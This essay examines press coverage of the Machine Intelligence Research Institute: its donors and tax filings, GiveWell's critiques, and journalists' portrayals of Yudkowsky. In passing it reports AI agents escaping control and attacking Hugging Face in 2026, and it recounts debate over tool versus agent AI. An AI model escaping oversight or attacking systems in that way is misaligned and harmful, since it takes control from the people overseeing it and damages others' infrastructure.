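Older critics did not change their minds. Torres (2026) accepted in the title of *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* that the range of respectable opinion had moved, and regretted it. TESCREAL is a label that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru gave to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and longtermism. Konstantinou notes that they place Yudkowsky inside it. On this view, MIRI belongs with the companies it wants to stop. Torres was founding an institute to oppose the whole group. In Quillette that month, Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) repeated another old distinction, between AI safety and AI doom, which allows a reader to take safety seriously while dismissing MIRI's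 forecast.

MIRI responded to the autumn's events by announcing that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that the giveaway was "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In the same post, they went through the year's escaped agents and hacking incidents, then considered how the book had aged.

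In November MIRI turned to advertising. Working with the agency Don't Panic, it made a short film for cinemas, planned outdoor advertisements in New York, and set up a website called *Do not accept*. The site takes the form of a contract that the AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for. The first of its seven terms reads, "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control." As evidence, the site cites a Reuters report on the Hugging Face attack.

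In rcc (2026), *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong user doubted that the film would persuade anybody new. The user complained that the film gives no reason for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything people love, and so mainly convinces viewers that extinction would be bad. Someone replied that this seemed fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. The user also objected that neither the film nor the website defines "superintelligence". President Trump had recently begun to promote "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so some of the audience might think that MIRI wanted to ban all AI.

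## What the press has said about the institute's money

Almost all of the institute's money comes from donations. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for its founding in 2000, according to doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The institute began taking donations from the public in April 2001, ten days before Yudkowsky announced his paper on Friendly AI. The press has mentioned Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, more often than any other donor. Reporters mostly got the facts about him right, but they seldom compared his donations with anyone else's.

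### Two accounts of a dinner

In 2007 Tyler Emerson, then the executive director, told Abate that Thiel had met Yudkowsky through Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, who held regular salons for Silicon Valley thinkers and invited Thiel to dine with Yudkowsky. In 2015 Frank wrote in Harper's that Yudkowsky met Thiel at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005 and invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit.

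The two accounts probably describe the same evening, since Peterson could easily have hosted a Foresight dinner. They differ over who took the initiative. Emerson credits a well-connected go-between, while in Harper's Yudkowsky seems to have met a rich investor by chance and taken advantage of the meeting. Emerson already worked for the institute in 2005, so his version deserves some weight.

The date in Harper's fits the other evidence. According to Timelines, Thiel offered on 20 December 2005 to match donations up to $100,000. Donors reached the limit by the following February, and he joined the institute's board of advisors that month. He and later his foundation kept giving until 2015. The connection also helped DeepMind, whose founders met Thiel through Yudkowsky.

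### True figures without a total

Thiel would not tell Abate how much he had given. Two years later Myers reported in Forbes that it was more than $100,000. That was correct, but the total was already at least $225,000. Thiel had matched $100,000 in the first appeal, and the institute's tax forms record another $125,000 from him in 2007.

The Independent's 2010 phrase "bankrolled by the Silicon Valley dollar" is hard to check because it gives no amount. In 2012, the New York Observer reported that the Thiel Foundation had given at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as the next largest donor, and that the institute's tax form for 2010 showed assets of $462,470.

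ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of the tax filings, lists the same figure for assets. But assets are what an organisation owns at the end of the year, and they are a poor measure of its size. The institute's income in 2010 was $914,898. The choice of figure misled at least one reader of the Observer article, a LessWrong commenter who called the institute a "half-million dollar nonprofit".

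Frank reported that annual revenue passed $1 million for the first time in 2012. According to ProPublica, it rose from $946,356 in 2011 to $1,633,946 in 2012. About $332,000 of that came from selling assets, probably including the Summit, which the institute sold that December. Another $295,000 was income from its programmes. Frank's claim holds even if only gifts are counted, since they came to $1,006,055.

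According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first learned of the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. This supports Frank's view that the institute owed its money partly to Yudkowsky's rhetoric.

### What the tax filings add up to

ProPublica gives yearly figures from 2010 to 2024. Grouped into periods, they look like this:

| Period | Total income | Gifts | Notable donors |
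|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | $3.5 million | $2.4 million | Thiel, Jaan Tallinn |
| 2013–2016 | $6.9 million | $6.4 million | Thiel until 2015, Open Philanthropy from 2016 |
| 2017–2020 | $24.2 million | $23.5 million | Open Philanthropy, cryptocurrency investors |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $25.8 million | An anonymous cryptocurrency investor, Vitalik Buterin |
| 2022–2024 | $5.3 million | $3.4 million | No fundraiser |
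| All years | $65.5 million | $61.6 million | |

Gifts exceed income in 2021 because the institute lost about half a million dollars on assets it sold.

MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list of people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 and want recognition, puts the Thiel Foundation's total at $1,627,000. That is 2.6% of the gifts in the table. The total probably includes gifts from before 2010, which the table leaves out, so the true share is smaller. The list might also omit gifts that Thiel made personally, but another $500,000 would raise his share only to 3.5%.

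### Did one billionaire pay for it?

The LessWrong commenter who misread the assets also argued that a billionaire had "almost singlehandedly funded" Yudkowsky's operations. The fair test of that 2012 claim is the institute's income in its early years, since the gifts of 2021 came later.

The best evidence comes from GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. They roughly estimated that they had brought in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel (Karnofsky 2011). By those figures, Thiel supplied between 36% and 50% of the money. But the staff had underestimated their income. If their "past year" roughly matches 2010, Thiel supplied 33% of gifts and 27% of all income, based on the tax filing.

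The Observer's figure of $1.1 million for Thiel's donations allows a second check on his share of the institute's income, which was about $2.5 million from 2009 to 2011. If he had given it all in those three years, it would have been 44% of that income. But he had been giving for more than six years, so his share over the whole period was lower, unless the Observer's figure was well out of date.

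So the commenter was wrong about "almost singlehandedly". But Thiel's $250,000 would have covered nearly 40% of what the institute spent in 2010, and according to the Observer, no other donor had given a quarter as much. Losing him would have meant cutting staff or programmes, so a reporter had good reason to name him.

The commenter also assumed that whoever funds an organisation controls it. But Thiel sat only on the board of advisors. Two smaller donors, Edwin Evans ($639,196) and Blake Borgeson ($510,492), later had more formal power as unpaid members of the board of directors.

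The commenter also complained that Yudkowsky was "paid handsomely". His salary in early 2011 was about $80,000, according to Karnofsky, which was more than his colleagues earned but modest for someone in the Bay Area who could have worked as a programmer. The complaint would be easier to defend now, because filings on ProPublica show that his pay rose from $188,233 in 2022 to $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, more than twice what MIRI paid its chief executive. MIRI had paid another employee, Edward Kmett, almost exactly the same in 2021.

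### What GiveWell told donors

In June 2010 Karnofsky published a much more searching assessment of the institute on GiveWell's blog than any newspaper had published. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

The argument in the comments was about very small probabilities. Karnofsky worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody promises an outcome so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Nick Beckstead replied that voting isn't foolish, even though a single vote in some American states has only about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. He estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million lives on average, counting only people already alive. A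 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that would therefore be worth about seven lives.

Karnofsky replied that low odds did not bother him if he trusted the estimate, and that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths. He objected that he had no basis for any estimate of the institute's chances, and felt he was assigning a number only because his brain could not handle one small enough. Beckstead's arithmetic doesn't answer this objection, because it needs a starting probability.

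In the interview the following February, the staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money. They said a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but they were still laying the groundwork. Karnofsky said he accepted many of their most controversial views but had seen no impressive achievements. He suggested that people with real insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless, such as translation software. The staff answered that publishing useful AI techniques could bring a dangerous AI closer.

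An angry LessWrong user later complained that Karnofsky had talked to someone who ran the visiting fellows programme and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. The complaint is only partly fair. Jasen Murray, the main interviewee, ran that programme, but Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, read the interview notes and sent corrections about the money.

Karnofsky gave his full reasons in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a very long post on LessWrong. He had three main objections to the institute's plan:

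- Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked the design of a Friendly AI, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if somebody then switched it on. Complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, whereas an agent would act on its own calculation. He thought a very intelligent tool would be far safer, and could help people work out the theory of Friendliness better than anyone could without it.
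- The institute's scenario depended on many separate assumptions. He thought it more than 90% likely that its distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He also doubted the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and he had seen no good evidence that its people were unusually rational. He was also dissatisfied with its public statements about a theft. According to Timelines, the institute lost $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts, and Amy Willey, an intern who became chief operating officer the next year, discovered the theft.

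Karnofsky did not count Thiel's support as a proper endorsement either. He had watched Thiel speak at the Summits and thought he wanted to speed up innovation in general, which was hard to reconcile with the institute's view that AI would be catastrophic by default. He guessed that Thiel might be giving money to support the Summit or ambitious technology in general. If so, neither Thiel nor the institute had adopted the other's views.

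Karnofsky advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a fund for later use instead. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director, had read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In his public reply he admitted that the institute had been badly run in the past and had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He said it had concentrated on recruiting supporters because a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year, which it did not have, as its tax filings confirm.

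He and Yudkowsky did not concede the point about tools. They argued that tools also have hidden dangers, so people would need the same experts either way. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He was right about the incentive, as the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 show. Karnofsky was still not convinced by the case for donating.

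His advice had no visible effect on the institute's income. Gifts rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013.

### From "strong reservations" to $15.9 million

Karnofsky's circle then became one of the institute's largest sources of money. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research.

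Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million, which was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Nick Beckstead, the official who investigated the grant, had argued with Karnofsky about voting seven years before. Open Philanthropy reports further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI puts Open Philanthropy's total at $15.9 million, nearly ten times what it lists for Thiel and about a quarter of all gifts from 2010 to 2024. The 2012 commenter's description of a charity that relied on one very rich household fits these years better than the years of Thiel's giving.

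Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, also gave more than Thiel, but only by $4,447. In 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal of their ideas, and had become a donor after failing to find one. That winter he and Evans matched $125,000 of other people's gifts, so MIRI received $250,000 in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away mostly Tallinn's money, has given MIRI another $3.4 million.

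### Cryptocurrency, and six years without an appeal

In May 2021 MIRI received its two largest gifts from individuals up to that time. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave MIRI 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry votes in a digital currency project, and that MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year until 2024 and required it to keep the remaining $5.6 million for 2025. Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, then unexpectedly gave MIRI $4,378,159 worth of Ethereum.

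Together they gave just under $20 million, which was more than the institute's total income from 2010 to 2017 and more than three quarters of the gifts it received in 2021.

MIRI could afford to change direction largely because of this money. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and from 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million. When Yudkowsky's essay appeared in TIME in 2023, MIRI could hire writers and policy staff without first raising money for a campaign. But most of the savings had come from people who gave when its main work was still technical research, and in late 2024 MIRI said it did not know how many of them would support the new work. It had planned a fundraiser for that year but dropped it because it had about $16 million, thanks in part to a good year on the stock market.

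The appeal in December 2025 was therefore the first real test. MIRI likes to hold two years' spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and to have $10 million left at the end of 2025, so it asked for $6 million to make up the difference.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its target. It was still, as MIRI said, the strongest fundraiser in the institute's history. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that $1.8 million came from about 350 donors and $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had promised to match their gifts. About a third of the donors' share arrived on 31 December. Of the donors, 195 were new, and they gave 38% of the $1.8 million.

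Two donors made up the shortfall within weeks. An anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January 2026, and Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. Together, these sums were almost four times what the fundraiser had brought in. MIRI had spent 2025 trying to reach the general public, with some success, but it still relied on a few rich donors for funding.

### The donors whom reporters name

The Independent named two donors, Thiel and Buterin, when it described MIRI in 2023 after the laughter at the White House. Naming Buterin made sense, but Thiel had stopped giving eight years earlier, and the article left out the two largest funders, Open Philanthropy and the anonymous investor.

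Thiel's name keeps appearing in coverage because readers know who he is and his politics suggest a story about the institute, as they did to the LessWrong commenter and to Harper's. Open Philanthropy is less famous and its reasons for giving take longer to explain, but a funder that gives millions to research it has serious doubts about would make an interesting subject.

Reporters can't profile the anonymous investor, because MIRI does not publish the person's name. MIRI wrote in 2021 that the investor had previously given $1.01 million in 2017, but its *Transparency and Financials* dates the investor's earlier gift to 2018 and attributes a 2017 gift to somebody else. If the 2021 account is right, the investor has given about $16.6 million in total, slightly more than Open Philanthropy.

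Harper's came closest to identifying the later source of the money, though it had no way of knowing this. Frank began his article with Buterin's Ethereum, which nobody could use yet, but the investor he described, lectures and politics included, was Thiel. Buterin has since given MIRI $5.4 million, more than three times as much as Thiel.

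## How the founder and his critics are described from 2001 to 2026

Reporters who wrote about the institute's money kept coming back to Thiel. Those who wrote about Yudkowsky kept coming back to his schooling, his intelligence and his likeness to a religious leader. They did so even when he was a minor figure in the story. Kahn (2016), in *The Happiness Code*, covered a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality for the New York Times Magazine, and found room for his education and his love life in a few sentences about him. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, an Indian newspaper's edited reprint of Roose's 2025 profile, has far more of both. The main portraits compare as follows:

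| Year | Piece | How it presents him | Personal details | Outside authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | McCullagh, Wired News | Activist hurrying the singularity along | Age, no high school or college | Unnamed AI researcher and Alon Halevy, both unimpressed |
| 2010 | Maisonneuve | Kurzweil's critic, then his partner | Questioning Kurzweil from the audience | Jamais Cascio, against the movement |
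| 2010 | The Independent | Does not mention him | None | Demis Hassabis, who thought it too early to analyse the danger |
| 2012 | Tiku, New York Observer | Messianic figure | IQ, private life | Thiel, as a donor |
| 2015 | Frank, Harper's | "Autodidact" | Breakdown at eleven, face, body | Michael Vassar, a former colleague, in favour |
| 2016 | Horgan, Scientific American | "Stubbornly original theorist" | No college, marriage | None; Horgan is the sceptic |
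| 2016 | Kahn, New York Times Magazine | "Controversial figure" | Left school after eighth grade, polyamory | Anna Salamon, from his own circle |
| 2023 | TIME's list | A founder of AI alignment | No high school or college | Sam Altman, in a selfie |
| 2025 | Roose, in DT Next | "Doomsday preacher" | Health, Orthodox Jewish family, hat, beard | Altman, in favour; Ben Goertzel, on his self-regard |
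| 2025 | Watkins, New Statesman | "Guru" | Burnout at eleven, brother's death | Altman and Thiel, as reasons for distrust |
| 2026 | Gioino, Fortune | Presents Soares, a former Google engineer | Soares's lack of retirement savings | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic |

Seven of the eleven pieces mention Yudkowsky's lack of schooling. Some coverage includes private details but omits more useful ones. DT Next says that he began dating Gretta Duleba, a relationship therapist, in 2023, but leaves out that she also managed MIRI's communications, which would matter more to a reader trying to understand the book campaign.

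### Why he left school

Journalists have given three different reasons why Yudkowsky left school. McCullagh wrote in 2001 that Yudkowsky thought the danger from unfriendly AI was so close that he had no time for a traditional adolescence. Frank quoted an autobiography that Yudkowsky had since removed from his website. It describes a breakdown of will at eleven and a half: "I can't do anything. That's the phrase I used then." According to DT Next, he dropped out after eighth grade because of chronic health issues.

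Yudkowsky gave his own explanation in January 2010, in a video answering LessWrong readers' questions. He said that after grade school he "just couldn't handle the system". Around puberty he had gone through what he called a "spontaneous massive will failure", which he said could also be called depression. He could not get things done, though he had not become more pessimistic. It took him a long time to get out of it, and he thought there was a good case that he was still in it and just handled it better.

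This fits Frank's account and Watkins's "burnout". It is also compatible with "chronic health issues", though that vague phrase could also suggest a physical illness, which he may have had as well. The breakdown and the departure were not necessarily the same event. American pupils usually finish eighth grade at thirteen or fourteen, so he stayed on for a year or two unless he was ahead of his age group.

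McCullagh's reason does not fit the dates. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky says he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996, when he was sixteen or seventeen. At eleven he had expected to work on nanotechnology. He thought at first that superintelligence would be good, and began to worry about unfriendly AI only years later. So fear of AI cannot have driven him out of school, though the singularity may well have been a reason not to go back.

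McCullagh himself may have connected Yudkowsky's leaving school to his belief in the singularity. He quotes only a remark that people who take the singularity seriously tend to live on "a shorter time scale", which doesn't explain why anybody left school. Yudkowsky had disclosed the breakdown in the autobiography, which he had posted by 2000. The error in Wired News makes him sound like a fanatic who gave up an education for a belief, while the later accounts describe a boy who became unable to carry on.

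### Autodidact and genius

"Autodidact" is an accurate description of Yudkowsky. He says on his website that he does not have a Ph.D., should not be called "Dr.", and does not work within the academic system. He once wrote that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful". Horgan thought Yudkowsky's writing showed "the arrogance of the autodidact", with edges that formal education had not dulled, and considered this part of his charm.

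Yudkowsky had read some of the field's own books closely, although the word can suggest someone who has read none. In 2010 he praised *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and said it had taught him that AI had made much more progress than people gave it credit for. But he had no examiners or supervisors whose job was to tell him when he was wrong. Reporters can fairly point that out, but they should then ask who checked his work, and none of them does so in these pieces.

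The stories about his intelligence go back to childhood tests. Yudkowsky (2005), in a mailing-list post titled *The ways of child prodigies*, gave his SAT score at eleven as 1410 out of 1600. He wrote on LessWrong in 2010 that he had tested at an IQ of 143 when he was twelve or thirteen, and that the highest result he had seen written down put him at the 99.9998th percentile. These two results do not agree, since on the usual scale about one person in 500 has an IQ of 143 or more, while that percentile means one in 500,000. Yudkowsky doubted the higher figure because the testers had scored him against the grade above his own. He suspected that 143 was about as high as the other test could measure.

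In 2005 he also qualified his SAT score, writing that he had been nothing like a high school graduate with the same score because he knew more in some ways and less in others. At that age he too had planned to build flying cars, powered by cold fusion. At about thirteen he believed he had disproved Cantor's diagonal argument, the proof that some infinities are larger than others. He found the "blatantly obvious flaw" a week later, went looking for another disproof, and then realised that this was how people become cranks.

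In the same post he said he had always disliked being called a "young genius", because it was like admiring a dog for being able to write at all, however badly. He knew that an early score predicts later achievement only loosely, so the best guess about any prodigy is that they will become a less remarkable adult. He responded by repeatedly telling himself, "I will not revert to the mean."

As a teenager he had a theory that accounted for both the talent and the breakdown. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, argued that if a simple change could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, evolution would already have adopted it. Any such change still available must therefore have drawbacks. He called a person with such an enhancement an "Algernon", after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. An Algernon might, for example, have more neurons in one brain module and fewer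 in its neighbours. A reader of his blog later reminded him that he used to claim to be an Algernon. Yudkowsky disputed another item on the reader's list but not this one. In 2010 he still thought that some areas of his brain had received extra neurons while others had been "shortchanged".

He also withdrew many other claims. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he writes that for years he believed he had been cleverer than his parents as a boy. He realised only in his twenties that this was impossible, because their SAT scores as adults would have beaten his at eleven. He says the same overvaluing of intelligence led to the institute's founding error, the belief that a superintelligence would be moral.

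*The Level Above Mine*, from the same series of essays, is about people Yudkowsky considered better than himself. He had not mastered any subject as well as the physicist E. T. Jaynes had mastered probability theory. He asked Marcello Herreshoff, his collaborator on the problem of an AI that must trust its successor, whether he knew anyone substantially more intelligent than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, which Yudkowsky said was "not what I wanted to hear". Yudkowsky considered that Conway's brain might just specialise in something else, then admitted he might be "strictly dumber than Conway". He said he was writing partly so that some younger reader could overtake him.

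None of this appeared in the profiles. DT Next includes Goertzel's recollection that the young Yudkowsky seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough to create human-level AI. That is good evidence about the teenager Goertzel met, and it is consistent with the line about saving the world at the end of the Wired article. But a reader in 2025 would naturally take it as a description of Yudkowsky at 46.

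*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer kept encountering the view that Yudkowsky has an unparalleled ability to think about AI, and adds that Yudkowsky had expressed this view himself. He seems to have stopped claiming to have the most powerful mind while still claiming to have the best judgement about AI.

### Prophet, preacher, guru, cult

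The religious labels imply different criticisms. "Prophet" and "preacher" describe someone who warns people, which Yudkowsky plainly does. "Guru" adds followers who defer to him. "Cult" implies that a group controls its members, and a writer who uses the word should show how. Watkins calls the rationalists and their offshoots "an often racist cult" but gives no example of anyone being controlled. The Times was more cautious, calling Rationalism a loose movement "or a religion, depending on whom you ask".

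Yudkowsky does not accept the comparison. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and was nearly an atheist by eleven. When he argued with his parents about Judaism, they told him that logic has limits and that he would understand when he was older. When Horgan asked whether he was religious in any way, he said no and added that humanity should treat religion as a mistake, say "Oops" and get on with its life.

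Scholars of religion have found this hostility interesting. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had foreseen it and not helped to build it. The post alarmed some readers, and the site deleted it. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper in the journal *Implicit Religion*, traces how the idea draws on older religious arguments. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. The paper treats the expectation of a singularity with a will of its own as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that work like religion among people who would not call them religious. It describes this as especially striking in a community that wants to perfect human reason and looks down on belief in God.

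Its references include Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* and a debate over a paper titled "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic", meaning based on faith. Aeon's *fAIth* (2017), written for general readers, asked why the most avid believers in AI are aggressively secular yet use "eerily religious" language.

Such scholars have plenty of material. In 2010 Yudkowsky called the present "crunch time for the entire human species", and said that an intergalactic civilisation depended on people now alive. He thought that anyone who faced this squarely could not justify giving up any part of that future for present enjoyment, but he said that very few people could live that way and that he was not one of them. He made allowances for this, as religious orders have had to, and advised that a Wall Street donor earning $500,000 should keep $100,000 instead of $50,000, because more people would follow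 a less punishing example.

Kahn saw something similar at the workshop. About 48 people shared one house for four days, ended each session by chanting "3-2-1 Victory!", and as far as she could tell never left it. Salamon, a co-founder of the center, acknowledged that its aims were, in Kahn's word, "proselytic". One participant told Kahn that self-help was "just the gateway" and that the real goal was to save the world.

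The comparison is useful to a reporter who wants to know how the community recruits, what it demands and how its members might behave under strain. Truthdig's worry about lone attackers depends on this kind of knowledge. The comparison is less useful for deciding whether AI is dangerous. The comparison with Pascal comes closest to helping with that question, because it is a criticism of reasoning in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. That criticism fits Roko's post, and Karnofsky objected to donating to the institute on similar grounds. It does not fit Yudkowsky's main argument, because he thinks extinction is almost certain and so does not need infinite stakes.

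Yudkowsky told Horgan that psychoanalysing people does not settle questions of fact. He gave the example of someone who disbelieves in closet goblins only because foolish people believe in them, when the right method is to open the closet and look.

He overstated this a little, by the standards of the probability theory he recommends. Suppose a reader puts the danger at 10 per cent, then learns that the people warning about it resemble a religious movement. If such movements form equally often around real and imaginary dangers, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If they are twice as likely to form around imaginary ones, it should fall to about 5 per cent. The long history of failed predictions of apocalypse is a reason to lower the estimate somewhat. But 5 per cent would still be a very large risk, and the reader cannot judge from the comparison whether 10 per cent was a sensible place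 to start.

Watkins goes further than other critics in replacing Yudkowsky's argument with a different one. He contrasts Yudkowsky with the mystic Simone Weil, whose God withdrew from the universe to make room for it, and complains that Yudkowsky's AI is God as "the biggest and most powerful superhero". This may be good criticism of Yudkowsky's imagination, but a machine that compares poorly with Weil's God could still kill people.

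### Who judged him

In 2001 McCullagh asked two people who worked on computers, though one was anonymous and neither discussed the design in the paper. Later reporters, including Frank, Horgan, Roose and Watkins, mostly raised the main doubts themselves. The only named person Frank quotes on Yudkowsky's ability is Vassar, who called him "actually incomprehensibly smart" and said his aesthetics were worse than Vassar's own. Reporters without a specialist to consult can also get the argument wrong. Kahn wrote that Yudkowsky feared machines would become sentient, hide it and decide to eliminate us, but Yudkowsky's argument does not need sentience.

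Robin Hanson was a qualified opponent whom the press could have consulted throughout this period. He debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. The book of the debate, by Hanson and Yudkowsky, runs to more than 700 pages, including a summary by Kaj Sotala and a later technical report. Frank introduces Hanson as Yudkowsky's "former co-blogger" and the inventor of a scheme for government by betting markets. Watkins calls him a major influence on Yudkowsky's ideas and style. Both descriptions leave out the years Hanson had spent explaining why he thought Yudkowsky was wrong.

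*On Deference* proposed a different test, judging Yudkowsky by his past predictions, which any journalist could do without knowing much about AI. Its writer reviewed Yudkowsky's old work and got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of his career. The older beliefs had turned out wrong, and the unresolved ones looked overconfident. The forecasts for 2010 support this. Yudkowsky can reasonably disown his opinions at seventeen, but a forecaster who leaves out his early misses will look better than he should. The test has a weakness too, because a short list of dramatic predictions is weak evidence about the next one, and he was right early on that AI would become a matter of world importance.

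By 2025 the press was giving Yudkowsky credit, sometimes too much. DT Next says he "more or less invented" the field of AI safety. It introduces three ideas as what he "calls" or "called" orthogonality (the claim that intelligence and goodness are separate), instrumental convergence (the claim that very different goals lead to similar harmful strategies), and the intelligence explosion. But Bostrom had argued for the first against Yudkowsky in 1998, Omohundro had presented a version of the second at the 2007 Summit, and the third was I. J. Good's idea. The publisher's promotional page for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares calls them "two pioneering researchers".

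The timing suggests that the labels for Yudkowsky improved mainly because AI advanced and powerful people took up the subject. Reporters went on calling him an autodidact and a controversial figure for years after his long debate with Hanson became public. TIME put him on its list in 2023, after ChatGPT was released and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed a statement about extinction. Konstantinou and Kraus, the reviewers who examined his argument most closely in 2025, were not the ones who promoted him. Halevy's objection from 2001 no longer held by 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using reasonably intelligent machines. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the subject deserved attention, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

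Some prominent supporters, such as Jaan Tallinn, had examined the argument for themselves, but readers saw only the endorsements, which can count for or against Yudkowsky. DT Next cites Altman's suggestion of a Nobel Peace Prize as a sign of Yudkowsky's importance. Watkins also cites it, adding that "the worst people in the world already admire this guy".
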